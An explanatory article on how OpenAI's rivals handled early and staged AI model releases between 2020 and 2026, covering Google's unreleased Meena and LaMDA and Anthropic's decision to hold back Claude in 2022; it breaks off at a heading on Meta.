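# Early and incremental release of AI models: what OpenAI's rivals did, 2020 to 2026

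## What releasing early and in steps means

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for releasing successive AI models to the public early and using what it learns from each one to make the next one safer. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has argued for some version of this since 2019. Whenever its rivals finish training a model, they also have to decide who may use it, how soon, and on what terms. Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and the Chinese labs have chosen very differently, and several have changed their approach over time.

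A trained model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. A developer can keep the file to itself, let other people send questions to a copy on its own servers, or publish the file for anyone to download. These options differ in who can access the model and how much control the developer keeps.

### Forms of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but harder for anyone to control. Large companies rarely reach the most open level, where the developer publishes training data and code along with the weights. Staged release, which the paper also counts as a level, is a way of moving between levels. Leaving out those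 two and counting invited testers as a separate group gives five forms of access.

| Form of access | Who can misuse the model | What the developer can observe | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff, and anyone who steals the weights | Whatever it chooses to log | Yes |
| Invited testers | The testers, and anyone they let in | Requests to its own servers, but not password-sharing | Yes, unless testers hold the weights |
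| API | Customers and the users of their products | Requests, accounts, volume of use | Yes, for one customer or for all |
| Public app | Anyone who can open the app | Conversations and accounts | Yes, by withdrawing the app or changing the model |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Almost nothing after the download | No |

Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it, but also from checking the developer's account of it. Solaiman points out that developers of closed systems choose what to show. Some developers of image generators have published only pictures of animals and human silhouettes, which give little idea of how their models depict people.

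Invited testers solve part of this problem. Stability AI, a British start-up, planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, starting with a version on its own servers, but the weights leaked twelve days later. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson, Adeli and colleagues (2021) worried that auditors who depend on a developer for early access might withhold unflattering results for fear of losing it. They proposed that a neutral board choose the testers instead.

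An API (application programming interface) lets customers' software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer can log the requests, limit their number and close accounts. OpenAI (2024), in a comment to a US government inquiry into open weights, described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If OpenAI had published those models' weights, the hackers could have run them on their own machines without dealing with OpenAI. The company had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the technical reasoning is hard to dispute.

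Solaiman ranks public apps as more closed than APIs, because an app's users can do little beyond typing a request and reading the result. Ranked by audience size, apps would be the more open of the two. A developer can take an app down overnight, but by then its competitors have learned, at the same time as everyone else, that such a product works and that people want it.

Publishing the weights is the only step that nobody can undo. Solaiman notes that users can remove the safety filters, and that the main limit is hardware, since a large model needs more computing power than most people own. Asking people to apply before downloading is an unreliable barrier, because researchers share copies.

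### Two senses of "incremental"

Releasing "in steps" can mean that each new model is only a little more capable than the last. It can also mean that a developer releases one model, however capable, to a gradually larger audience. OpenAI's own history shows that a developer can do one without the other, though people tend to treat them as the same thing.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), but declined to release it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed the decision to fears of misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI instead released a version with 124 million parameters, followed by one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. It called this staged release, and intended the gaps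 between versions to give people time to assess each one and discuss its implications. Selected partners in AI and security research received the larger versions early.

OpenAI's partners did learn more about GPT-2 between releases. Partners at Cornell University asked people to score the credibility of its text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. In its November announcement, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI cited the small size of that last gain as a reason to release the full model. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That claim is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could not directly see what people did with the weights it had published. It could look for public signs of abuse, but it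 conceded that it could not know of every threat.

The delay also could not have lasted much longer. By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, had adopted a similar staged approach, as had a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, a size it described as equivalent to what others had already made public.

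GPT-3 followed in 2020. It was a large step in capability (OpenAI later called it "much more capable than any previous language model on every benchmark"), but the company widened access slowly. OpenAI (2020) offered the model only through an API, in a private beta for approved customers. Staff reviewed each proposed application before it could go live, asking how open-ended it was and who would use it, and OpenAI promised to cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam or covert political campaigning. The company argued that widening access over time was safer than publishing a model whose "access cannot be adjusted" afterwards. The first reason it listed for choosing an API, though, was that it needed revenue to pay for research.

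ChatGPT reversed the pattern, pairing a small step in capability with a free release to the general public from the first day. When OpenAI (2022) launched it on 30 November, the underlying model was a close relative of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that follows written instructions, and came from a series that had finished training early that year. OpenAI presented the launch as the latest step in its "iterative deployment", with safeguards that drew on lessons from GPT-3. Willison (2023), a programmer and blogger, quoted a press account that staff had bet on the number of users in the first week, with a highest guess of 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million in five days. Many employees, including some in safety roles, had not realised that it was launching. If small steps are meant to avoid surprises, this one did not, because far more people used ChatGPT than the company expected.

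The public was also trying out a model older than OpenAI's best. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says GPT-4 had finished training that August, and its *Our approach to AI safety* says the company spent more than six months making the model safer before release.

### OpenAI's reasons and the objection

By early 2023 OpenAI had gathered its case into one essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The essay gives three reasons for releasing models on the way to AGI.

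One argument for releasing early is that developers learn from use. Altman wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made planning "in a vacuum" very difficult. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that misuse of its API often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, and that deployment had taught it far more than research alone would have. This is the developer's own account, though it is plausible. It also supports some forms of access more than others. An API or an app leaves a log that the developer can study. Open weights let outside researchers study the model's internals, but the developer can see little of how the model is misused.

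Altman's next reason is that if capable systems arrive gradually, people and institutions have time to see what the systems do, adjust the economy and write regulation while the stakes are still fairly low. This benefit depends on how much time passes between releases, and the essay doesn't commit OpenAI to any interval.

The remaining reason is to avoid one large jump. A developer that builds in private and then releases a far more powerful system has, in Altman's phrase, "one shot to get it right". In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he also reported that many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to come soon and for progress from there to be slow, partly because an early start leaves less of a "compute overhang". A compute overhang is unused computing power that builds up while AI development lags behind, so that whoever finally uses it can leap ahead all at once.

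All three reasons assume that the next system will resemble the present one closely enough for lessons to carry over. OpenAI later said so itself in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with outsized caution because it then expected AGI to arrive as a sudden break, and that it adopted iterative deployment once it came to see progress as continuous. It called the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test" in which people who expected a sudden break saw harm and those who expected continuity saw a chance to learn. It also cautioned that lessons from earlier models and training methods are useful but not definitive for later ones.

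The main objection to iterative deployment is that each release speeds up competitors. Rivals learn from a successful product which methods work and that customers exist. Investors then fund similar products, and a company that fears falling behind has a reason to cut its own testing short. This objection doesn't dispute what OpenAI says about learning from use, but it does challenge the second reason, giving society time to adapt. If every release brings the next one closer, whoever makes it, society gets less time. Altman concedes the possibility in his essay, where he lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that might one day outweigh the benefits and says that OpenAI would then change its plans significantly. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, had already acted on a similar worry when it held back its chatbot Claude in 2022.

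OpenAI's defenders can reply that rivals would have reached the same capabilities anyway, and the case of GPT-2 seems to support this, since several groups rebuilt it within months. But those groups did so while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, prompted by a technical paper and some striking samples. Keeping the weights private therefore does little to meet the objection that releases speed up the field, and a developer that took the objection seriously would also have to keep quiet about its results. The overhang argument has a similar weakness, because it assumes the supply of computing power grows whether or not anyone releases a model, when a popular release helps persuade investors to pay for more chips. How much any single release speeds up the field is an empirical question, and OpenAI acknowledged the risk in its early texts without trying to measure it.

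OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) still named iterative deployment as one basis of the company's Preparedness Framework, its written rules for models with dangerous capabilities. But *How we think about safety and alignment* allows for exceptions, saying OpenAI might one day limit a risky model to trusted users. OpenAI did this with some launches in 2026, and that year it also withheld a model altogether.

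### Three tests of a norm

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's rivals adopted its practice as a norm than whether they released models. Solaiman found in 2023 that the field had no overarching standard for responsible release and no body to set one, so the evidence has to come from what companies do and how they explain it.

The simplest test is whether most developers release early and in steps. This requires a separate count for each sense of "incremental", because a company can publish a new model every few months without ever widening access gradually, or slowly extend one powerful model to more testers after years without a release.

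Frequent releases alone prove little, however, because a company that sells subscriptions will release improved models often whatever it thinks about safety. A developer that cites only customers and competition is following the market, so it also matters whether developers give OpenAI's reasons: that they expect to learn from use, that the public needs time to adjust, or that a sudden leap would be dangerous.

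The last test of a norm is whether a company that breaks it feels obliged to explain itself, and whether others demand an explanation if it does not. In Solaiman's timeline, language models were mostly open up to February 2019, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. OpenAI wrote at length to justify its choice, called it an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. By this test, the norm in 2019 was open publication, and OpenAI broke it.

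## Google's unreleased chatbots, 2020 to 2022

Google had Meena, a chatbot that could talk about almost any subject, nearly three years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It published a paper about Meena but did not let the public use the chatbot. Google restricted access to Meena's much larger successor, LaMDA, almost as tightly. When ChatGPT launched, outsiders could try LaMDA only as invited testers or through a few narrow demonstrations.

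### Meena

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) described a model with 2.6 billion parameters, somewhat larger than GPT-2, trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. To measure how well it talked, they had crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) hold 100 conversations with it and judge whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to what the person had just said. Replying "That's nice" to someone who says they love tennis makes sense but isn't specific, because the same reply would fit dozens of other conversations.

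The score is the average of the two percentages. The second question stops a dull chatbot from doing well. The team built a dummy program that answered every question with "I don't know" and everything else with "ok". Its replies made sense 70% of the time but were never specific, so it scored 35%.

Meena scored 79%. Mitsuku and Cleverbot, the best of the older chatbots in the comparison, scored 56%, and people talking to each other scored 86%. People nearly always made sense, but a quarter of their remarks were not specific. The score does not measure safety, and Meena got its score with a filter that removed potentially toxic replies.

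Google explained in a single sentence why it was withholding Meena. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* that safety and bias were a key focus and that, given the difficulties, Google was "not currently releasing an external research demo". They had measured only sensibleness and specificity, so outsiders had no figures to judge how serious the difficulties were. OpenAI had defended its decision on GPT-2 at far greater length a year earlier.

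The same post said that Google might make the trained model available in the coming months to help other researchers. Preferring this to a public demo would be strange if Google's main worry was misuse, since a demo is much easier to withdraw than a released model. It makes more sense if Google was worried about what Meena might say to the public under Google's name.

### LaMDA

Google announced LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) in May 2021. Its largest version, described in *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), had 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena and not far short of GPT-3's 175 billion. The paper's main finding was that size alone did little to improve safety. Before any further training, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 87.5% on the paper's safety measure and the 137-billion-parameter version scored 88%.

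Fine-tuning, a second round of training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, helped much more. Crowd workers chatted with LaMDA, sometimes trying to provoke it, and other workers rated its replies. The team then trained LaMDA to predict those ratings. In use, the model drafts several replies, discards any whose predicted safety falls below a threshold, and ranks the rest by a score that gives making sense three times the weight of being specific or being interesting.

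The team also trained LaMDA to check its drafts with a search system, a calculator and a translator. In one example, LaMDA drafted a claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró, whose career was largely over before her first solo exhibitions. It searched for the two names, found no support for the claim and sent the user a different fact, with a link to its source.

| Measure | What counts as a success | Before fine-tuning | After |
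|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | The reply makes sense and contradicts nothing earlier | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| Specificity | The reply fits this conversation in particular | 49.8% | 79.0% |
| Interestingness | The reply is likely to catch attention or arouse curiosity | 15.8% | 25.7% |
| Safety | The reply breaks none of Google's safety objectives | 88.0% | 95.2% |
| Groundedness | Authoritative sources support the reply's factual claims | 57.9% | 73.2% |

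Thoppilan and colleagues averaged the first three rows into a measure of quality. They calculated groundedness only over replies that made claims about the outside world, and more than a quarter of those still lacked support. Even a grounded reply could be false if its source was wrong. Nearly one reply in twenty failed the safety test, but workers had tried to provoke the model in the test conversations, so ordinary users would presumably have seen fewer failures.

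Thoppilan and colleagues reported that LaMDA was still far below crowd workers on safety and groundedness. It could answer simple factual questions but couldn't handle complex reasoning, and it sometimes made up details about the person it was talking to. In one sample conversation it correctly said that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had not landed on the moon, then wrongly said that he had brought back moon rock. The safety score treated mild and severe failures alike, reflected American social norms, and missed slow harms such as users becoming dependent on the chatbot. The researchers also warned that people might attribute a personality to the system or use it to impersonate someone. They called LaMDA a recipe from which production-ready versions might eventually come.

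Thoppilan and colleagues admitted that most of the people who tried to provoke LaMDA found common problems but missed rare ones, which could be severe. They proposed larger and more varied groups of testers, working continuously, with help from "trusted partners". OpenAI responded to the same problem by releasing models early and watching what happened. Both approaches rely on more people using the model, but in Google's approach the company chooses them.

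### AI Test Kitchen

Google's first step towards a public release was an app called AI Test Kitchen. When Google previewed it in May 2022, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that the demos might produce offensive text, the technology news site 9to5Google reported. The app began to reach users on 25 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). Google admitted small groups from a waiting list in the United States, starting with Android phone owners. By October it had opened registration in New Zealand.

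Those who got in could try three LaMDA demos, according to 9to5Google's *Google opens AI Test Kitchen waitlist registration as gradual US rollout starts*. In "Imagine It", they named a place and explored an imaginary scene there. In "List It", they named a goal and received a list of smaller tasks. "Talk About It" was a conversation about dogs, designed to test whether LaMDA could stay on one topic. Users could rate the replies. Google (2022) told prospective users that the demos "aren't finished products" and that it wanted to learn from their feedback. According to Android Central's *Google's AI Test Kitchen lets you teach its AI better conversational skills*, the aim was to reduce inaccurate or offensive replies.

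This staged release was unusually narrow because Google restricted both who could use AI Test Kitchen and what they could do with it. Google chose the uses in advance, whereas GPT-3's first customers had proposed their own, so the app was poorly suited to discovering uses or misuses that nobody at Google had thought of.

A smaller trial with professional writers gave LaMDA's testers more freedom. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* that Google invited several authors to use a writing assistant built on LaMDA. They found that it wrote poorly, with clichés and some gender bias. But several used it as a faster and more decisive version of Google search, the company's main business, asking for a list of rabbit breeds and their magical qualities or for an account of Venice in 1700.

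### Pressure for a public launch

Some Google researchers thought the company should go further. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*, summarising a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, described two researchers who had built a chatbot more than two years earlier and expected it to change how people searched the internet. Executives held it back, reportedly because they feared for Google's reputation and its search advertising business, worth about $200 billion.

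In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that LaMDA was sentient. Most experts dismissed the claim, and Google fired him after he published a conversation with the model. Thoppilan and colleagues had already listed the risk that people would attribute human qualities to a chatbot. Lemoine did so even though he knew he was talking to software, so there was reason to expect that some members of the public would do the same if Google released a chatbot. Google nevertheless went ahead with AI Test Kitchen that year.

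After OpenAI launched ChatGPT, an employee asked at a company-wide meeting in December 2022 whether Google had missed an opportunity, given how long it had had LaMDA. CNBC reported the exchange, and other outlets relayed it. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, replied that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur. He said such models "can make stuff up", and joked that one might tell you elephants lay the largest eggs. Pichai said Google had to be "bold and responsible", according to 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022), and called 2023 a point of inflection for conversational AI.

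Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* explained that if LaMDA produced hateful or false text, people might trust Google's search results less. The article recalled Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that voiced sympathy for Hitler within 24 hours. But neither executive ruled out a launch. Google already used language models inside search, where users didn't see them, and Dean said the company was "absolutely looking" to put them into products more prominently. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reported that Google would wait until it was more confident that it could rely on the system.

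### Why Google held back

Dean stressed factual errors as the reason to wait, and LaMDA's groundedness score supports him. The design of AI Test Kitchen also fits this explanation, since an invented detail does little harm in an imaginary scene. But errors don't explain the decision not to release Meena, for which Adiwardana and Luong cited safety and bias, leaving factual accuracy for later work. Errors also can't explain why Google changed its mind, because it released its chatbot Bard in 2023 with the problem still unsolved. After the release, Pichai told an interviewer that "no one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problem" (Murray, 2023), meaning that models still presented false statements as fact.

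Google's wish to protect its search business better explains the timing. Google depends largely on advertising that people see when they search, and a chatbot that answers in a paragraph gives them less reason to visit other websites. Search Engine Land's summary mentions a related fear, that the loss of visitors would worsen Google's disputes with news publishers. Google could avoid both problems by waiting, but only until a rival offered such a chatbot, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* quoted a Morgan Stanley analyst on the fear that language models would now take market share from Google, which would give Google a commercial reason to release its own.

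There is little direct evidence for this explanation, however. It consists mainly of a newspaper's account of what executives feared, while the executives who spoke on the record talked about reputation and accuracy. The explanation is also less convincing for Meena, which was built for small talk and whose fixed set of test conversations contained no factual questions of the kind people type into a search engine.

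Of Google's reasons for not releasing its chatbots, safety as a matter of principle is the one documented over the longest period. Google cited it in January 2020. Thoppilan and colleagues later derived LaMDA's safety objectives from Google's published AI principles, which include building and testing for safety. In November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, told the Associated Press that it would not be responsible for Google to let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls", as O'Brien reported. Neither his remark nor the 2020 statement can have been a rationalisation of having lost to OpenAI, since both came before ChatGPT. In December 2022, James Manyika, another senior executive, spoke of "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*).

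But the LaMDA paper sets no score at which the model would be safe enough to release, so outsiders could not tell whether a safety score of 95.2% was a reason to wait or to launch. Google's treatment of its own critics also counts against the view that it held the model back purely on principle. O'Brien notes that the company had forced out prominent researchers who were studying the technology's risks.

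Dean's comparison with a small start-up is probably the best explanation for Google's caution. OpenAI could publish a chatbot that made things up and lose little, because few people relied on it for facts. The same mistakes from Google could damage its search engine, which depended on people's trust, and before ChatGPT Google could expect little revenue from a launch. The concerns about safety and accuracy were real, but they were easiest to act on while Google lost nothing by waiting. Google declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

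## Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022

Like Google, Anthropic had an unreleased chatbot when ChatGPT launched. Anthropic was a San Francisco start-up of roughly 50 people, and its chatbot was called Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice president for research until late 2020, when he and six senior colleagues resigned to found the company. Unlike Google, Anthropic had no search business to protect, and a successful chatbot could have made it famous. Amodei has said he held Claude back because he feared that a launch would set off a race between developers. That risk is the main objection to iterative deployment.

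### What Anthropic had, and when

Anthropic first explained the decision, very briefly, in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. The company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research rather than deploy it publicly. It said it had since started to deploy Claude because the best publicly available models were no longer so far behind. The explanation is part of a passage about why Anthropic generally doesn't publish research that makes AI more capable. The company did not want to speed up progress, and it wanted to be careful about demonstrating what the best models could do.

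Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, gave a later date and a more dramatic story. According to Perrigo, Anthropic had just finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, and it was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Amodei chose to continue internal safety testing rather than release it, because he wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT "some three months later", which would put the decision around the end of August.

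Ben Mann, another co-founder, recalled in a 2025 interview that Anthropic had a version of Claude for friends in Slack, a workplace messaging service. In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic had an early version of "Claude 1" before ChatGPT, NDTV reported. He said the company did not release it because "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely.

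The dates are fairly easy to reconcile, because developers train a chatbot in several rounds. A first version could have existed in spring and a much better one in summer. Anthropic had kept Claude back for about six months when ChatGPT appeared if the wait is counted from spring, or three months if it is counted from the end of August.

Anthropic's explanations of the decision changed in emphasis over time. In 2023 *Core views* put safety research first and did not mention a race in explaining the decision, although it warned elsewhere that competition could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems. By 2024 the race had become the main reason, and by 2026 Amodei was also describing what the decision had cost. He could not have known that cost in the summer of 2022, since even OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to be so popular. Perrigo's estimate that the decision probably cost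 Anthropic billions of dollars was made with hindsight.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and all of it dates from after ChatGPT's success. There is a little outside support. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, said in 2024 that he had discussed the company's policy with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and had understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones, letting someone else raise the standard first. Reuters also found people who remembered rumours of an Anthropic chatbot in November 2022. It is therefore reasonable to accept that Claude existed and that Anthropic was deliberately holding it back, but its quality in 2022 is much harder to check.

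Claude was probably not far ahead of what other companies had in private. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and Google had LaMDA. Amodei told Kamath that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models". Anthropic mainly withheld a public demonstration that an AI chatbot could be useful and popular.

### The argument for waiting

A successful launch attracts investment and competitors, and companies rushing to catch up have a reason to shorten their testing. If Anthropic could delay the start of this race, everyone would have more time for safety research.

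How much time a developer gains by waiting depends on its rivals. Suppose developers A and B each have a chatbot good enough to start a race, and the race starts when either releases. A could release today. If it instead waits for up to a year, the race starts whenever B would have released anyway, or at the end of the year if B waits too.

| What B does if A waits | How long A's decision delays the race | What happens to A's lead |
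|---|---|---|
| Also waits for a year | Twelve months | A can still launch first |
| Releases in three months | Three months | B takes it |
| Releases next week | One week | B takes it |

If company A delays a release, the delay does the most good when its rival, company B, would also have waited. A also loses the least in that case. If B is about to launch, A gives up its lead and the delay achieves almost nothing. A cannot see B's plans, so it has to guess whether B will wait.

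Amodei compared his decision not to release Claude in 2022 to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to release a model without knowing what the other will do. Each scores 3 points if both wait and 1 if both release. If only one releases, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. A does better by releasing whether B waits (4 points against 3) or releases (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both release and score 1, although both could have scored 3 by waiting.

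The result depends on how much a developer gains by releasing alone. If that gain falls from 4 points to 2, a developer that trusts its rival to wait does best by waiting too. Amodei told Perrigo that he wanted to change the industry "so there is no prisoner's dilemma". A binding rule on testing before release might do this, because a company could then gain little by skipping tests. Anthropic could not change the industry in this way alone by keeping its own chatbot private.

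Waiting can also hold back safety research. In *Core views*, Anthropic argued that some safety problems appear only in the largest models, so researchers need access to those models to study them. It worried that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. Training large models is expensive, and a company that always lets its rivals launch first will find it harder to raise the money. Anthropic was able to wait once, but if it had waited every time, it might have lost the means to do the research that waiting was meant to support.

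In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's essay, Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive, partly because he saw no discussion of incentives or of how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs. This is a little harsh, since the essay mentions competitive races and the danger that safety research might speed up deployment. But he was right that incentives needed more attention. The case for waiting depends on a prediction about what rivals will do, and the company's founders, funders and employees all stood to gain from moving faster.

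### What the delay achieved

The race that Amodei had feared began when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By TIME's dates, Anthropic delayed the race by about three months and lost its lead, which is the middle case in the table. According to NDTV, Amodei gave Kamath a similar estimate, saying that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". He had been less sure in 2024, when he told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

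Even a few months may be an overestimate, because it assumes that Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT. Other chatbots had not. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports that Meta's BlenderBot had flopped earlier in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees doubted ChatGPT would do any better. A small start-up might have launched Claude to a limited audience and attracted little notice, in which case withholding it gained nothing. But ChatGPT itself used a model that was only a small step beyond its predecessors, so a free and easy-to-use Claude might well have had a similar effect. It is impossible to know now, and it is also unclear how much safer anyone's models became in the time gained.

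Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Amodei later said that Anthropic could release its model because "the arms race has kicked off". Both Anthropic and Amodei pointed to what rivals had done, and neither said that Claude had failed a safety test in 2022 and passed it by 2023.

Anthropic also had financial reasons to launch. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had invested $500 million in the company, collapsed in November 2022, and Google invested about $300 million early the next year. Having a product helps a company attract new investors. No direct evidence shows that the need for funding decided the timing, but it would have been a reason to launch whether or not the race had begun.

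The delay nevertheless earned Anthropic a good deal of trust. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a 2023 paper that contrasted it favourably with the release of ChatGPT. She and her co-authors argued that by waiting until another company had a similar product on the market, Anthropic had shown that it was willing to avoid frantic corner-cutting. Perrigo likewise found that many people in AI safety saw the decision as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money.

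### Whether Claude hastened ChatGPT

Some people believe that Claude helped start the race even though Anthropic kept it private. As early as March 2023, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, guessed that OpenAI had built ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. The commenter gave this a probability of only about 30%.

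Three years later, a Reuters investigation carried in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026) made a more detailed claim, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters reported that OpenAI had been working on a "super-assistant" while its co-founder John Schulman separately built a chat interface, and that managers had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, according to the report, Sam Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to release one of their own quickly. One person remembered a sudden push to "ship this in two weeks".

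Members of the ChatGPT team have described the launch differently. In Techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), they recalled debating whether to build a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, while Schulman argued for a general chatbot. Some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was already in development. These recollections are compatible with the Reuters account, because the team could have debated the timing before the chief executive made the decision for his own reasons. A sudden decision would also explain why the launch surprised many OpenAI employees.

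The claim is plausible but unproven. It rests on what anonymous people remembered more than three years later, when the two companies were bitter rivals preparing to sell shares to the public. None of the accounts shows how the rumours reached Altman. There is no evidence that news spread through the friends who could use a version of Claude, though that is an obvious route.

If the Reuters account is right, the rumours brought OpenAI's chatbot forward by about three and a half months, from March 2023 to the end of November 2022. That is roughly the time Amodei says the world gained. He could still be correct that keeping Claude private was better than launching it in August, but the race would have started earlier than if Anthropic had never built Claude or had kept it completely secret. The argument for waiting assumes that rivals speed up in response to a public launch, but on this account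 a rumour was enough to make OpenAI do so.

### The dispute over Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which Perrigo called the most capable AI system then available to the public by some measures. Anthropic said in its announcement that Opus, the largest version, outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Several people on LessWrong objected that Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier.

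The argument was mostly about whether Anthropic had been honest. Few commenters thought Claude 3 itself was dangerous, and it was not far ahead of other models. One commenter pointed out that, apart from a test of difficult science questions, it did little better than the original GPT-4, which was by then a year old, and worse than a newer version of GPT-4.

The critics' best evidence came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's earliest funders. He came away from a conversation with Amodei believing that the company was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern recalled something similar from October 2022. Others said that Anthropic staff had given the same impression to people considering jobs at the company. In a 2023 podcast interview, Amodei said that Anthropic "didn't cause the big acceleration" that followed ChatGPT. On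 a different podcast, he said it shouldn't be racing ahead or building models far bigger than everyone else's. These remarks suggest restraint but don't rule out releasing the best model on the market.

Nobody produced a written promise, and there was some evidence against one. A leaked investor presentation said the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". That is hard to reconcile with a plan to stay in second place permanently, although a company could in principle build the best model and keep it private.

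bhauth (2024), in *Anthropic AI made the right call*, defended the release on different grounds. If OpenAI alone had the best model, investors would give it most of their money and it could charge high prices. With several comparable companies, investors would split their money and expect lower profits. This reverses the argument for withholding Claude in 2022, which assumed that a successful new chatbot attracts more money to the whole field. bhauth's version works only if the total amount of investment stays roughly fixed, and after ChatGPT it plainly did not. Anthropic alone had raised more than $7 billion by the time of Perrigo's profile.

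An Anthropic employee replied to the critics in the discussion beneath *Anthropic AI made the right call*. He said he had talked regularly with senior staff before he joined and had never heard them mention the commitment the critics described. He recalled people at Anthropic saying that they wanted to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety. He took these as general thoughts about strategy, and attributed the belief in a promise to "an honest miscommunication" that grew as people repeated it. A critic answered that another employee had described the idea as widespread in 2022, the year before the first employee joined. The first employee said he had seen that statement and thought the critic was misdescribing it.

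Another participant suggested that staff might have spread the idea deliberately, known about it and left it uncorrected because it helped the company, or never realised how many people believed it. It is difficult to accept that they never realised, since Moskovitz was a major funder and got his impression from Amodei himself. Deliberate deception would need stronger evidence than recollections of private conversations. The explanation that fits best is that staff knew about the belief and didn't correct it, and Anthropic's public statements probably contributed. *Core views* said that the company began deploying Claude once the gap with public models was smaller, which a reader could easily take as a rule for future releases.

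If Anthropic ever had a rule against releasing models well beyond the state of the art, it had replaced that rule before Claude 3. When asked directly, the company said that it had no such policy and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, makes release depend on how much harm a model could do and how good its safeguards are. The policy also bars Anthropic from excusing a dangerous model by pointing to equally dangerous ones from other companies.

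The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions. In 2022 Anthropic held back a model because of how rivals might react, though it did not describe the model itself as dangerous. Under the newer policy it could release such a model at once, even if the model was the best in the world. But it would have to withhold a dangerous model or restrict access to it, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, even if a competitor released a similar one. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a later critique of the company, says that its leaders never clearly acknowledged that they had changed their policy.

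## Meta from Galactica to the LLaMA leak, 2022 to March 2023

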